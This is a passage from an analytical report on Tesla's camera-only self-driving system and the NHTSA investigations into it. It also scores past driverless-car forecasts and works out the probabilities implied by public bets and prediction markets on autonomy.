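The most direct evidence about cameras comes from an investigation that NHTSA opened in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, and which now covers nine. In one of them, in November 2023, the sun was low when a Tesla using FSD killed a 71-year-old woman on an Arizona motorway. She had left her car to help direct traffic after an earlier crash. Tesla has settled with her family, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026).

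Tesla's cars had software meant to detect when the cameras could not see properly and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the regulator reviewed, FSD either did not recognise that glare or dust had impaired its view or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the regulator revealed further crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla later began work on an update, and its own analysis suggested that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine cases.

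For a driverless car, failing to detect poor visibility is more worrying than poor visibility itself, because the argument that a camera-only car can slow down assumes that it detects the problem. Nine crashes are far too few to show how often this failure occurs, especially as NHTSA suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. Tesla says that a newer way of reading the raw camera signal, which it calls direct photon counting, prevents glare from degrading the image. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know which cars had it.

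That month the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically comes before a recall. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* puts the number of vehicles covered at 3.2 million. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) demanded everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests that radar helped, but NHTSA has not published the document, and it could describe either a few such cases or a general weakness of cameras.

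The regulator opened its other large FSD investigation, into breaches of traffic law, in October 2025. It covers 2.88 million cars and began with 58 reports of violations such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic, according to 新华社's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). Fourteen of the reports involved crashes, which injured 23 people. Lidar would probably have prevented few of the red-light violations, because it cannot detect the colour of a signal.

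In July 2026, NHTSA also closed a four-year-old evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the braking had posed little demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, in Model Y cars with an employee in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. It started removing the monitors in January 2026. It began offering rides with no employee aboard in Dallas and Houston in April, according to its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026), and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July. Its taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area still had safety drivers, according to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). The company was preparing to start service in Phoenix and Las Vegas.

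By the end of September, Tesla's taxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without a supervisor inside. The reported total in early August was 380,000, so they had driven most of those miles in the previous two months. Waymo's total in June was already more than a hundred times Tesla's September total.

Two million miles are too few for firm conclusions about safety. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 1.61 airbag crashes per million miles, and at that rate Tesla's taxis would have had about three over this distance. Even if they had none, the 95 per cent upper bound on their rate would be 1.5 per million miles, barely below the human rate.

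On 3 September, Tesla added the Cybercab to the Austin fleet. It is a two-seat car built as a taxi, with no conventional steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Like Tesla's other cars, it uses cameras without lidar. It serves only the areas Tesla has opened.

The Cybercab was in eight crashes in its first two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four happened during driverless taxi work at about 5 miles per hour or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two that injured someone happened in faster tests with a test driver aboard. We can't calculate a crash rate without the Cybercab's mileage, and another driver may well be at fault in a low-speed crash.

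Motorhead found a different problem in the federal reports, which mention five interventions by remote operators. The service would fall short of Level 4 on those trips if the operators steered the taxis out of situations that the system could not handle safely, but not if each car had already stopped safely by itself, as in SAE's delivery-vehicle example.

American manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal equipment standards. NHTSA opened an audit of the Cybercab's certification on the day the car entered service. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that there are 1,000 Cybercabs and asks, among other things, whether Tesla certified them by treating some standards as inapplicable. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency then ordered Tesla to answer under oath, with possible penalties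 of about $139 million. Tesla had until 30 October to respond to the agency's 21 requests.

In October NHTSA also took up a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. Its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes. The table compares the four cases by how relevant each is to the choice of sensors.

| Case | Opened | Vehicles | Would lidar or radar have helped? |
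|---|---|---|---|
| FSD crashes in glare, fog and dust | October 2024 | 3.2 million | Probably in some of them |
| FSD breaking traffic laws | October 2025 | 2.88 million | Rarely, since most of the difficulty is reading signals and lanes |
| Cybercab certification | September 2026 | About 1,000 | Not relevant |
| Robotaxis speeding in school zones | October 2026 | About 1,000 | No, since the car has to know the limit and when it applies |

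### Why the two fleets cannot settle the argument

Waymo has a long record of injuring fewer people than human drivers do, and Tesla does not yet have one. The companies also differ in software, use of maps and years of driverless experience, so the gap in their records can't be confidently attributed to lidar.

Tesla's and Waymo's crash records also measure different things. A person supervises the car for most of Tesla's miles, and that person prevents some crashes but may cause others by trusting the system too much. Waymo publishes detailed safety data but leaves motorways out of its comparison with human drivers. Tesla's federal reports are heavily redacted.

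Comparing the crash rates of Tesla's and Waymo's taxis would not be enough to show whether cameras alone are as safe as cameras with lidar and radar. If Tesla's rate were higher, less mature software could be the reason. If the rates were equal, Tesla might have achieved that by choosing easier streets and not driving in the rain.

Two well-known tests from 2025 gave conflicting evidence about the value of lidar. In March the YouTube presenter Mark Rober drove a Tesla on Autopilot and a car with lidar towards a child-sized dummy. In artificial fog and heavy rain, the Tesla hit the dummy and the lidar car stopped. In July the Chinese car-review platform Dongchedi tested 36 models in staged hazards, including six on a motorway. Two Teslas passed five of the six motorway tests, the best result, ahead of many rivals with lidar. Rober's test suggests that lidar helps when cameras cannot see, while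 Dongchedi's suggests that good software can matter more than lidar when cameras can see. But both tests compared whole cars from different companies, so neither isolated the effect of the sensors.

Researchers have come closer with recorded data. They can train one network on camera images from a public collection such as nuScenes, which contains drives in Boston and Singapore, and another on the same images plus lidar. The networks that use both have generally located objects more accurately. But greater accuracy does not translate directly into fewer crashes, because a half-metre error in a parked van's position may not affect how the car drives.

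A fair comparison would use one model of car, with all three sensors and the same maps. Engineers would train two complete driving systems on the same trips, giving one only the camera data, and use equal time and computing power for each. Switching off lidar in a finished Waymo would be unfair because its software was trained to rely on lidar. Testers would then run both systems through the same staged hazards in clear weather, glare, fog, spray and darkness. They would have to count unnecessary stops as well as crashes, because a car that stops whenever it rains lightly could avoid crashes without being useful.

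The camera-only system could also run in the background on public roads while the full system drove. Engineers could record each time it missed something that lidar or radar detected, then check by hand which was right. That would give an estimate of how often poor sensing causes a dangerous mistake, which Dolgov's argument depends on. This comparison would not show what the camera-only car would have done next, so the staged tests would still be necessary.

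Tesla may already have data from a simpler version of this experiment. When it removed radar in 2021, it had similar cars on the road with and without the sensor. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for any validation it did in poor visibility before and after the change, and for the distance at which its sensors detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. The answers would cover an old radar much coarser than today's, and not lidar. But they could show whether Tesla's cars performed worse without radar, and by how much.

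## How forecasts of driverless cars have fared

In January 2021, Elon Musk said he was "highly confident" that Teslas would drive themselves more reliably than a person by the end of the year, but they did not. Every year since 2013, Musk has predicted when some form of self-driving would arrive. Executives at Google, Ford, General Motors and Lyft have also missed dates they predicted. Sceptics have been wrong too. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to everyone in San Francisco more than seven years before the earliest date one prominent sceptic had given for such a service.

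### What makes a forecast scorable

Nobody can score a forecast unless it names an event, a place and a date. In January 2024 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, warned that there "may" be another AI winter, a period when funding and interest in the field fall, "just around the corner", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). Investment in AI grew enormously instead, but nobody can call his forecast strictly wrong because he wrote "may" and gave no date.

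The predicted event is usually the hardest part of a forecast to pin down, because "self-driving" has changed meaning. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, recalls that people first used the term for a family car that needed no driver, on board or remote. That is close to Level 5. Most people now mean a taxi service that works in certain cities, which is Level 4. Tesla has also sold a Level 2 system under the name Full Self-Driving.

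Whether a forecast came true can depend on what "self-driving" means. In August 2022 Musk hoped to have "self-driving in wide release at least in the U.S." by the end of the year. That November, Tesla opened its test software to every North American customer who had paid for it. Musk met his date only if supervised driving counts as self-driving. In July 2023 he expected "maybe what you would call four or five" later that year, meaning Level 4 or Level 5. That covers a wide range of abilities, since even a campus shuttle can be Level 4.

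In 2019, Musk told investors that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Brooks responded with a more precise forecast in *AGI Has Been Delayed*. He proposed counting the Tesla taxis in service on 31 December 2020 that had no safety driver, let the public choose a destination and pay, and shared ordinary streets with human drivers. He predicted there would be none. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies, offered to eat the million robotaxis if they appeared, and Brooks agreed to join him. When the date came, no Tesla taxis met Brooks's criteria.

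### Twelve dated forecasts

In the table, the lead is the time from the forecast to the promised date. The delay is the time from the promised date to the event, or to December 2026 if the event has not happened. If a forecast gives only a calendar year, the promised date is 31 December of that year.

| Made | Forecast | Promised date | Lead, years | Outcome | Delay, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
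| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google: ordinary people can use driverless cars within five years | September 2017 | 5.0 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 | 3.0 |
| September 2013 | Musk: Teslas can drive 90% of miles autonomously within three years | September 2016 | 3.0 | Not without a driver watching | 10.2 so far |
| December 2015 | Musk: "complete autonomy" in about two years | December 2017 | 2.0 | Not yet | 9.0 so far |
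| August 2016 | Ford: a car without steering wheel or pedals in a ride service in 2021 | December 2021 | 5.4 | Argo AI, Ford's self-driving partner, closed in 2022 | 4.9 so far |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft: most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | September 2021 | 5.0 | Human drivers still provide most rides | 5.2 so far |
| November 2017 | General Motors: driverless taxis at scale in big cities in 2019 | December 2019 | 2.1 | Its Cruise division began a small paid service in San Francisco in June 2022 | 2.5 |
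| January 2018 | Brooks: no driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city before 2032 | January 2032 | 14.0 | Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 | 7.5 early |
| April 2019 | Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | December 2020 | 1.7 | None in 2020, and far fewer than a million now | 5.9 so far |
| May 2019 | Brooks: no driverless Tesla taxis on 31 December 2020 | December 2020 | 1.6 | Correct | None |
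| July 2020 | Musk: "basic functionality" for Level 5 complete this year | December 2020 | 0.5 | Not yet | 5.9 so far |
| January 2025 | Musk: paid, unsupervised rides in Austin in June | June 2025 | 0.4 | Rides began on time with a safety monitor; Tesla started removing monitors in January 2026 | 0.6 |
| June 2025 | Musk: a Tesla drives itself from the factory to a customer's home by 28 June | June 2025 | Under 0.1 | Correct | None |

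Companies made ten of the forecasts, and nine missed their dates. Three of the nine have since come true in some form, between seven months and three years late. All three were for taxi services, each of which began in a single metropolitan area. The other six were for general autonomy or a large commercial fleet. On average, those six were made about three years ahead and are already almost seven years overdue.

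Forecasts with short deadlines were not always accurate. Musk gave himself less than six months to finish the basics of Level 5 and is nearly six years late. Brin gave Google five years and missed by three. The two forecasts that Musk met or nearly met in 2025 also had short deadlines, but each covered only a single city or a single trip.

The table cannot show how often forecasts fail in general, because people remember bold promises that failed better than dull ones that came true. Waymo made one of the duller forecasts. Brooks noted in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the company had taxis in five major cities in 2025 and planned to double that number in 2026. By the end of October it listed 15. Waymo was predicting more of something it knew how to do, since it had already opened in several cities.

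Waymo has been less accurate about passenger numbers. In 2018 it and Jaguar announced plans for up to 20,000 cars, enough for a million trips a day, within about two years of their expected introduction in 2020. In December 2026 Waymo was giving more than 500,000 rides a week, according to trend.at's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026). That is a little over 70,000 a day, or 7 per cent of the planned million.

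Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project and then co-founded the self-driving company Aurora, made forecasts in 2019 that were partly right. He said that small deployments would begin within five years and that the technology would then phase in over 30 to 50 years. Waymo and Cruise did begin small deployments in that time. But Urmson also expected tens of thousands of cars on the road within five years, and Waymo's fleet had not reached 4,000 after seven. Brooks took "30 to 50 years" as Urmson's date for Level 5. In a fuller version of the quotation, which a reader posted below Brooks's post, Urmson was describing how long the cars would take to spread and gave no date for the first Level 5 car.

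### Musk's forecast for 2027

On 3 December 2026 Musk told shareholders near Austin that he was 99 per cent confident Tesla's unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year". *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) reported the figure. The news agency APA's account on trend.at omits the percentage but agrees on the substance. He said he would be "shocked" if the software did not work everywhere by the end of 2027, though regulators would decide where people could use it.

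The forecast gives a place and a date, but "work" could mean anything from completing most trips without a correction to letting the owner safely sleep. Under the condition about regulators, Tesla could also claim success in countries where nobody is allowed to switch the system on. A fair test would be whether, by 31 December 2027, Tesla lets owners in at least one country sleep while the car drives itself on any road that people ordinarily use. A car that passed would be at or very near Level 5, and Carmack could win his bet two years early.

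Musk was more cautious at the same meeting about selling the Cybercab to private buyers. Tesla had said a month earlier that individuals could buy one by the end of 2026, for about $30,000 plus $300 a month for the software. Musk now said this would be "a little bit slow", because the car has no controls and its owner could not drive it outside the areas Tesla has opened. Tesla would have to remove those geographic limits within about a year for his main forecast to come true.

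His forecasts for 2026 are almost due. In January he expected fully autonomous Teslas in "somewhere between a quarter and half of the United States" and in dozens of major cities by the end of the year. In early December Tesla's robotaxis were running in eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). The two states have about 16 per cent of the country's people, so Tesla would reach less than a quarter of the population even if it served every town in both.

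Musk's past forecasts provide a rough check on the 99 per cent. Every year from 2015 to 2023, he forecast general autonomy within about three years, and he was wrong every time. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from a short record, gives the next forecast a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of being right after *n* failures and no successes. After nine failures, that is 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

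The formula treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed, which is unfair to Musk here because Tesla now has driverless taxis and had none during those nine years. Tesla's total distance without a driver was nearly 2 million miles at the end of September and had reached 10 million by December. If both totals count the same kind of driving, the distance grew fivefold in about two months. That growth is a good reason to put the chance of some large expansion in 2027 above 9 per cent, but a much weaker reason to expect a system that can drive in every country, since nearly all those miles come from a few warm cities.

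### Rodney Brooks's scorecards

Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He has kept that promise so far. He labels most events "no earlier than" a given year, some "by" a given year and a few "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. The table lists seven of his predictions about cars.

| Event | Brooks's date | Position in December 2026 |
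|---|---|---|
| First driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | No earlier than 2021 | Right, unless Phoenix's suburbs count, where Waymo opened in October 2020 |
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | No earlier than 2025 | Right |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Almost certainly right |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Wrong on a plain reading |
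| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | No earlier than 2035 | Open |
| A major city bans human drivers and parking from a sizeable area | No earlier than 2027, and by 2031 | First date nearly safe, second in doubt |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Right: the share was below 8.5% in 2025 |

Brooks thinks his predictions have "held up pretty well" and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. That is fair for much of the list, although many readers took him for a pessimist in 2018. In mid-2026 he declared the 50-city prediction correct 18 months early, because he expected Waymo to reach ten cities that year and did not think it would grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo was in 15 cities by October, more than he expected, but his conclusion still holds.

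A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes early, so a forecaster can make it safer by choosing a later date. Of the 18 car-related events in Brooks's full table, only the ban on human drivers also has a latest date, which he now says is "in grave danger". His predictions are good evidence that the industry was too optimistic in 2018, but weaker evidence that he knew when these events would happen.

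The hardest forecast to judge is the one for driverless taxis that pick passengers up and drop them off where they choose. Brooks has a category called "hemming and hawing" for events that seem to have happened sooner than he predicted, but not in the way companies had promised. His main example is Waymo, because companies promised cars that would drive themselves and, in his view, Waymo's cars rely on hidden staff. He points out that people answer passengers' calls, advise stuck cars and, through an app called Honk, earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a customer left open.

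Brooks's facts are right, but they do not make his 2032 prediction correct. His 2018 wording specified a "driverless" taxi and did not mention remote help or doors. His three conditions of May 2019 ruled out a safety driver in the car, and Waymo's taxis meet all three. His stricter account of what "self-driving" first meant excludes only a remote driver who controls the car, whereas Waymo's remote assistants give advice. Brooks accepts taxis with remote help when he counts cities towards the total of 50. If he applied the same rule to the 2032 prediction, he would have to mark it wrong.

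Brooks was also wrong about how driverless taxis would arrive. In replies to readers in 2019, he expected cities to change their roads to suit the cars, which would take a long time, and doubted that the cars could just replace human-driven ones on existing streets. Waymo instead prepared its maps and software, and its taxis share unmodified streets with everyone else. No city has cleared human drivers from a district to make room for them.

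Brooks has predicted that only Waymo and Zoox will matter to the success of self-driving cars in the United States in the years to 2036. He wrote in January 2026 that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service". In mid-2026 he still maintained that every Tesla taxi had a person in a front seat or in a car following behind, although Tesla had been offering rides with no employee aboard in Dallas and Houston since April. Tesla's 10 million driverless miles are now the best evidence against Brooks's prediction, which has nine years left to run.

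### Scenarios for Europe

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre combined published forecasts with interviews in *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (Duboz, Raileanu and colleagues, 2025). They collected 28 sources and drew up slow, baseline and fast scenarios for the European Union and the United Kingdom, giving the year in which each level of automation might reach 1 per cent of new car registrations.

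| Level | Slow | Baseline | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2030 | 2025 | Before 2025 |
| 4 | 2040 | 2035 | 2030 |
| 5 | No date | 2045 | 2035 |

Duboz and colleagues moved the baseline date for Level 5, originally 2040, after interviewing seven specialists in May and June 2023. Five of the seven expected no Level 5 car even by 2050, and one suggested 2045. They were pessimistic partly because some of them thought Level 5 would require suitable infrastructure and full automation of every other vehicle, whereas SAE requires only that the car can drive where people already drive.

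To fill in the years between, the study used the Bass model, which describes how a new product spreads. Some people buy it on their own initiative, and others copy earlier buyers. If *N* is the number of people who have bought so far, *M* the number who eventually will, *p* the strength of independent buying and *q* the strength of imitation, the number of new buyers in a year is

*pM* + (*q* − *p*)*N* − (*q*/*M*)*N*²

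Sales start slowly, speed up as buyers copy one another and tail off as the market fills. The researchers set *p* at 0.002 and adjusted *q* until the curves passed through dates and market shares they had already chosen. The 2045 date is therefore a judgement they put into the model, which adds no evidence for it.

A 1 per cent share also comes later than a first sale. Europeans register roughly 12 million new cars a year, so 1 per cent is about 120,000 cars. A company could start selling a Level 5 car in Houston in 2029, in time for Carmack to win his bet, but Europe might not reach that share until well into the 2030s.

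The sources published before 2019 tended to give earlier dates than the later ones. Duboz and colleagues also cite a 2023 review by Agrawal and colleagues, who found that companies and investors were more optimistic than public bodies and researchers. They also found that no earlier prediction about Levels 3 to 5 had come true by September 2022. That seems too harsh, since Honda had leased 100 Level 3 cars in Japan in 2021 and Waymo was carrying paying passengers around Phoenix. The finding makes sense only if the predictions required much wider use.

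### A date from an equation

Paul Perrone, who runs the self-driving company Perrone Robotics, tried to calculate the date instead of asking people for it. Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, concludes that Level 5 private cars will reach broad commercial use in 2067 and robotaxis in 2081. In simplified notation, his main equation is

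*T* = max(*fR*, *C*) + (1 − *f*)*R* + *V* + *A*

*T* is the number of years from 2024. *C* is the wait for a fast enough computer in the car, and *R* is the time engineers need to find and fix failures. They can do a fraction *f* of that work, which Perrone sets at 70 per cent, while they wait for the computer. *V* is the time for a final test without a fatal crash, and *A* is the time for production and approval. For private cars, *C* is 34 years, *R* is 10, *V* is 0.84 and *A* is 5. Engineers can do 7 of their 10 years of work during the 34-year wait, leaving 3 for afterwards, so *T* is 34 + 3 + 0.84 + 5, or about 43 years.

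The wait for computers therefore supplies 34 of the 43 years. Perrone assumes that a car may have to plan around 60 moving objects at once and that each extra object doubles the work. That comes to 2⁶⁰ operations ten times a second. He cuts the total to about 1 per cent to allow for engineers' short cuts, which leaves 1.25 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. He puts a 2024 car computer at 10¹³ and assumes that speeds double every 2.5 years, so

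*C* = 2.5 × log₂(1.25 × 10¹⁷ / 10¹³) ≈ 34 years

Adding or removing one object moves the date by 2.5 years. In the table, only one assumption in the equation changes at a time.

| Assumption | Broad use of Level 5 private cars |
|---|---|
| As published | 2067 |
| A car computer with 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about the rating of a Nvidia chip that carmakers were fitting in 2022 | 2055 |
| 50 moving objects instead of 60 | 2042 |
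| No wait for computers | 2040 |

The last row is probably closest to how today's cars work. A trained network predicts the likely movements and concentrates on the few that matter, much as a person does, rather than searching through every combination of what 60 road users might do. Perrone's allowance for shortcuts reduces the starting figure but keeps the doubling with each object, and the doubling causes most of the delay.

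The estimate of how long it will take to fix failures is even less stable. In the model, the rate of fatal failures falls as a power of the miles driven, so reaching the target rate takes (*a*/*r*)^(1/*b*) miles, where *a* reflects the failure rate at the start, *r* is the target rate and *b* measures how quickly the system improves. With Perrone's *a*/*r* of 10,000 and *b* of 0.4, that is 10 billion miles, or ten years at a billion real and simulated miles a year. But he gives 0.3 to 0.5 as a typical range for *b*, and the time ranges from about five weeks at 0.5 to more than 21,000 years at 0.3.

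Perrone predicts a later date for robotaxis than for private cars, mainly because he assumes that each fatal robotaxi crash kills two people instead of one. Fatal crashes in the United States kill about 1.1 people on average. If he assumed one death per crash, his robotaxi date would move from 2081 to about 2053.

Perrone calls the model a first attempt, and it is more useful as a list of things that take time than as a source of dates. His equation correctly allows some work to overlap and places approval after the design is finished. Readers can also see its assumptions and replace the weak ones, which they can't do with a chief executive's hunch. But giving a specific year implies much more precision than the inputs can support.

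### Why the dates were wrong

A company that promises driverless cars soon can attract investors, engineers and customers, and it may lose little by being late. All nine missed forecasts in the first table came from companies that stood to benefit from them. Ehsan put Tesla's market value at $1.68 trillion on the day of Musk's forecast, much of it dependent on autonomy. Investors sued Tesla in 2023 over Musk's earlier timelines, but a judge dismissed the case in 2024, accepting that his statements were vague corporate optimism.

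But incentives cannot fully explain the optimistic forecasts, because some of these companies believed their own forecasts and lost billions of dollars. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise before closing it, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion when Argo AI shut. Pessimists can also have a financial interest in their forecasts. Perrone's company fits self-driving systems to existing vehicles such as vans. In his model, vans on fixed routes are in broad use by 2032, but purpose-built shuttles only in 2060. He may be right about both, but these dates favor his company's business.

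Another common mistake is to treat a good demonstration as a nearly finished product. When Brin spoke in 2012, Google's cars had recently covered about 300,000 miles under computer control without a crash. By the rule from the RAND calculation, that record ruled out only crash rates above one per 100,000 miles, about three times the rate for human drivers. Brooks gives an example with a longer delay. He was in the audience in 1987 when the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced that a vehicle had driven itself on a motorway near Munich at 90 kilometres an hour. It was another 33 years before the public could ride in a car with nobody at the wheel.

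Demonstrations can also make a system look better than it is. In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a car driving itself, and Musk promised a trip from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" by the end of 2017. A Tesla engineer later testified that the company had mapped the video's route in advance and that drivers had intervened during practice runs. This explanation fits Brin and Musk well but Lyft poorly, because Lyft had no self-driving cars of its own in 2016. Zimmer may have relied on other companies' promises.

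Shifting definitions affect how forecasts are scored more than how they are made. Depending on the definition, Musk's Austin launch was on time or seven months late, and Brooks was more than seven years too cautious about taxis or could still be right. Under any reasonable definition, the forecasts failed for Ford, which never put its car without a steering wheel into service, and for Lyft, which still uses human drivers. But a vague term makes it easier to repeat a failed forecast, because the forecaster can point to whatever has arrived in the meantime.

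Forecasters' neglect of the long tail of rare situations best explains the largest delays. A taxi company can avoid much of the tail by choosing its streets and weather, and the three forecasts that came true late were for such services. Musk's 2013 forecast was for 90 per cent of all miles and his 2015 forecast was for complete autonomy, which left little or no room for such choices. These two forecasts are the most overdue in the table.

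In May 2017 Musk explained that a car that worked 99.9 per cent of the time would still not be safe enough to sleep in, then predicted that people would be able to sleep in theirs in about two years. Karpathy estimated that Tesla cut failures tenfold every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, two years would have taken a car from one failure in 1,000 trips to about one in 10,000. An owner who slept through two trips a day would then have a failure roughly every 14 years, and a million such owners would have about 200 failures a day between them.

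## What public bets reveal about the technology

A bet can be better evidence of what a person really believes than a prediction, because a bettor who gets the date wrong has to pay, while a chief executive who misses a promised date may lose little. How much better depends on the odds, the stake, the bettor's motives and the wording of the terms.

### The probability implied by the odds

Suppose someone bets that an event will happen, risking *A* to win *B*. If the event has probability *p*, the bettor's average gain is

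*pB* − (1 − *p*)*A*

Someone who risks *A* to win *B* if an event happens gains on average when the event's probability, *p*, is above *A*/(*A* + *B*). This threshold is the bet's *implied probability*. A risk-neutral bettor, who cares only about the average gain, should think the event at least that likely. For someone who risks $1,000 to win $4,000, the threshold is 20 per cent. The person on the other side risks $4,000 to win $1,000, so they should think the event at most 20 per cent likely.

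Carmack and Atwood each risked $10,000, so the implied probability was 50 per cent. If both were risk-neutral, Carmack thought in March 2022 that Level 5 would probably arrive by 2030, and Atwood thought it probably would not. The bet does not show how confident either was, since their probabilities could have been 95 and 5 per cent, or 51 and 49.

Even that conclusion assumes that both men were betting to make money, but neither can, because the loser pays a charity. The table shows how other motives change the lowest probability at which someone would bet $10,000 at even odds that an event will happen. The dollar values are invented.

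| The bettor's situation | Lowest acceptable probability |
|---|---|
| Cares only about the average gain | 50% |
| Also gets enjoyment and publicity worth $2,000, win or lose | 40% |
| Would have given half of the lost stake to charity anyway | 33% |
| Wins money for a charity, and values that half as much as cash | 67% |
| Is betting half of their savings | 63% |

The last row assumes that halving one's savings feels as bad as doubling them feels good. A rich bettor doesn't have that reason for caution, since $10,000 is only a thousandth of a $10 million fortune, but also has less reason to think hard before accepting a bet.

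Carmack suggested the bet partly for publicity, so the second row may be close to his situation. If each man valued the fun and attention at $2,000, Carmack would accept if he thought Level 5 was more than 40 per cent likely, and Atwood would accept if he thought it was less than 60 per cent likely. They could then have made the bet even if both put the probability at 45 per cent.

### Old opinions and moving prices

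A bet records two opinions on the day the bettors agree to it, so the 2022 bet between Carmack and Atwood wouldn't show whether either has since changed his mind. On a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price can change with the news. If a share costs 12 cents and pays $1, the implied probability is 12 per cent.

Manifold's prediction market *Tesla has more fully autonomous rides than Waymo in 2026?* stood at 27 per cent early in 2026. It later fell to 13 per cent, after traders noticed that Tesla's Austin fleet was shrinking. A private bet made in January would not have shown that change.

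A distant deadline distorts prices because it ties up the buyer's money. At 4 per cent interest, a share certain to pay $1 in five years is worth only 82 cents today. In a small market, one trader can also move the price a long way without any news.

### When the technology and the bet come apart

A bet's *resolution* is the decision, under its terms, on which side was right. The chance that a bet resolves yes can differ from the chance that the technology arrives. If *t* is the chance that the technology arrives by the deadline, then

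*P*(yes) = *at* + *b*(1 − *t*)

Here *a* is the chance that a bet resolves yes if the technology has arrived, and *b* is the chance that it resolves yes if the technology hasn't. Unclear wording, missing evidence and mistaken judges can affect both. In the Carmack–Atwood bet, a dispute over remote assistance could lower *a*, and Atwood's willingness to concede the bet over an impressive Level 4 taxi could raise *b*.

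Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of the technology arriving (*t*) is 10 per cent, and that the chance of a bet resolving yes is 80 per cent if it arrives (*a*) and 5 per cent if it doesn't (*b*). The overall chance of a yes is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9, or 12.5 per cent, and more than a third of that comes from cases in which the technology has not arrived. An outsider who sees a price of 12.5 per cent can calculate *t* = (*P*(yes) − *b*)/(*a* − *b*), but has to guess *a* and *b*. With *a* still at 80 per cent, guessing 10 per cent for *b* instead of 5 would reduce the estimate of *t* from 10 per cent to under 4.

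In June 2025, traders on Polymarket, a prediction market, were betting real money on whether Tesla would launch a driverless robotaxi service before July. Electrek reported that Musk called the market a "money-making opportunity" when the odds of a launch were 14 per cent. Traders had exchanged less than $500,000 at the time, and the total later passed $7 million.

The price fell even after Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin on 22 June. The terms required a service open to the general public and excluded invited testers, and Tesla was choosing its passengers. On 30 June the price was down to 2 per cent (Hetzner, 2025, *Tesla’s robotaxi service launched last week*). One account had spent roughly $50,000 on 420,000 shares, at about 12 cents each, for a chance at $420,000. Its owner may have been right that Tesla would have taxis on the road in June, but still stood to lose nearly all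 of that $50,000.

Musk knew more about Tesla's plans than any trader, but knowing the plans was little help to anyone who hadn't read the terms of the bet. The rule in Accrue's *Will Tesla launch a driverless Robotaxi service before July?* allowed a person in the car who was not in a position to take control, so the employee in the passenger seat was not the obstacle on Polymarket. The same launch led to a different result under other terms.

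| Question | Condition that mattered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket: a driverless service before July 2025? | The general public can ride; a monitor in the passenger seat is allowed | 2% on the last day |
| Manifold: a rollout in Austin as planned, by the end of June 2025? | At least Level 4, with no safety driver | Resolved no on 3 July |
| Manifold: Level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025? | The monitor must not be needed for safety | 11% in April 2026 |
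| Manifold: more autonomous rides than Waymo in 2026? | Nobody in the car is watching, ready to intervene | 13% in the spring of 2026 |

The second row is Manifold's *Will Robotaxis roll out in Austin as planned?*. The last question covers a different year, but a trader asked James Grugett, the Manifold co-founder who wrote it, whether he would have counted the summer 2025 rides. He said he would count most of them, because he cared about whether anyone had actually intervened. The Level 4 question excludes any ride that needed a monitor ready to intervene, even if the monitor did nothing.

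### Other bets and offers

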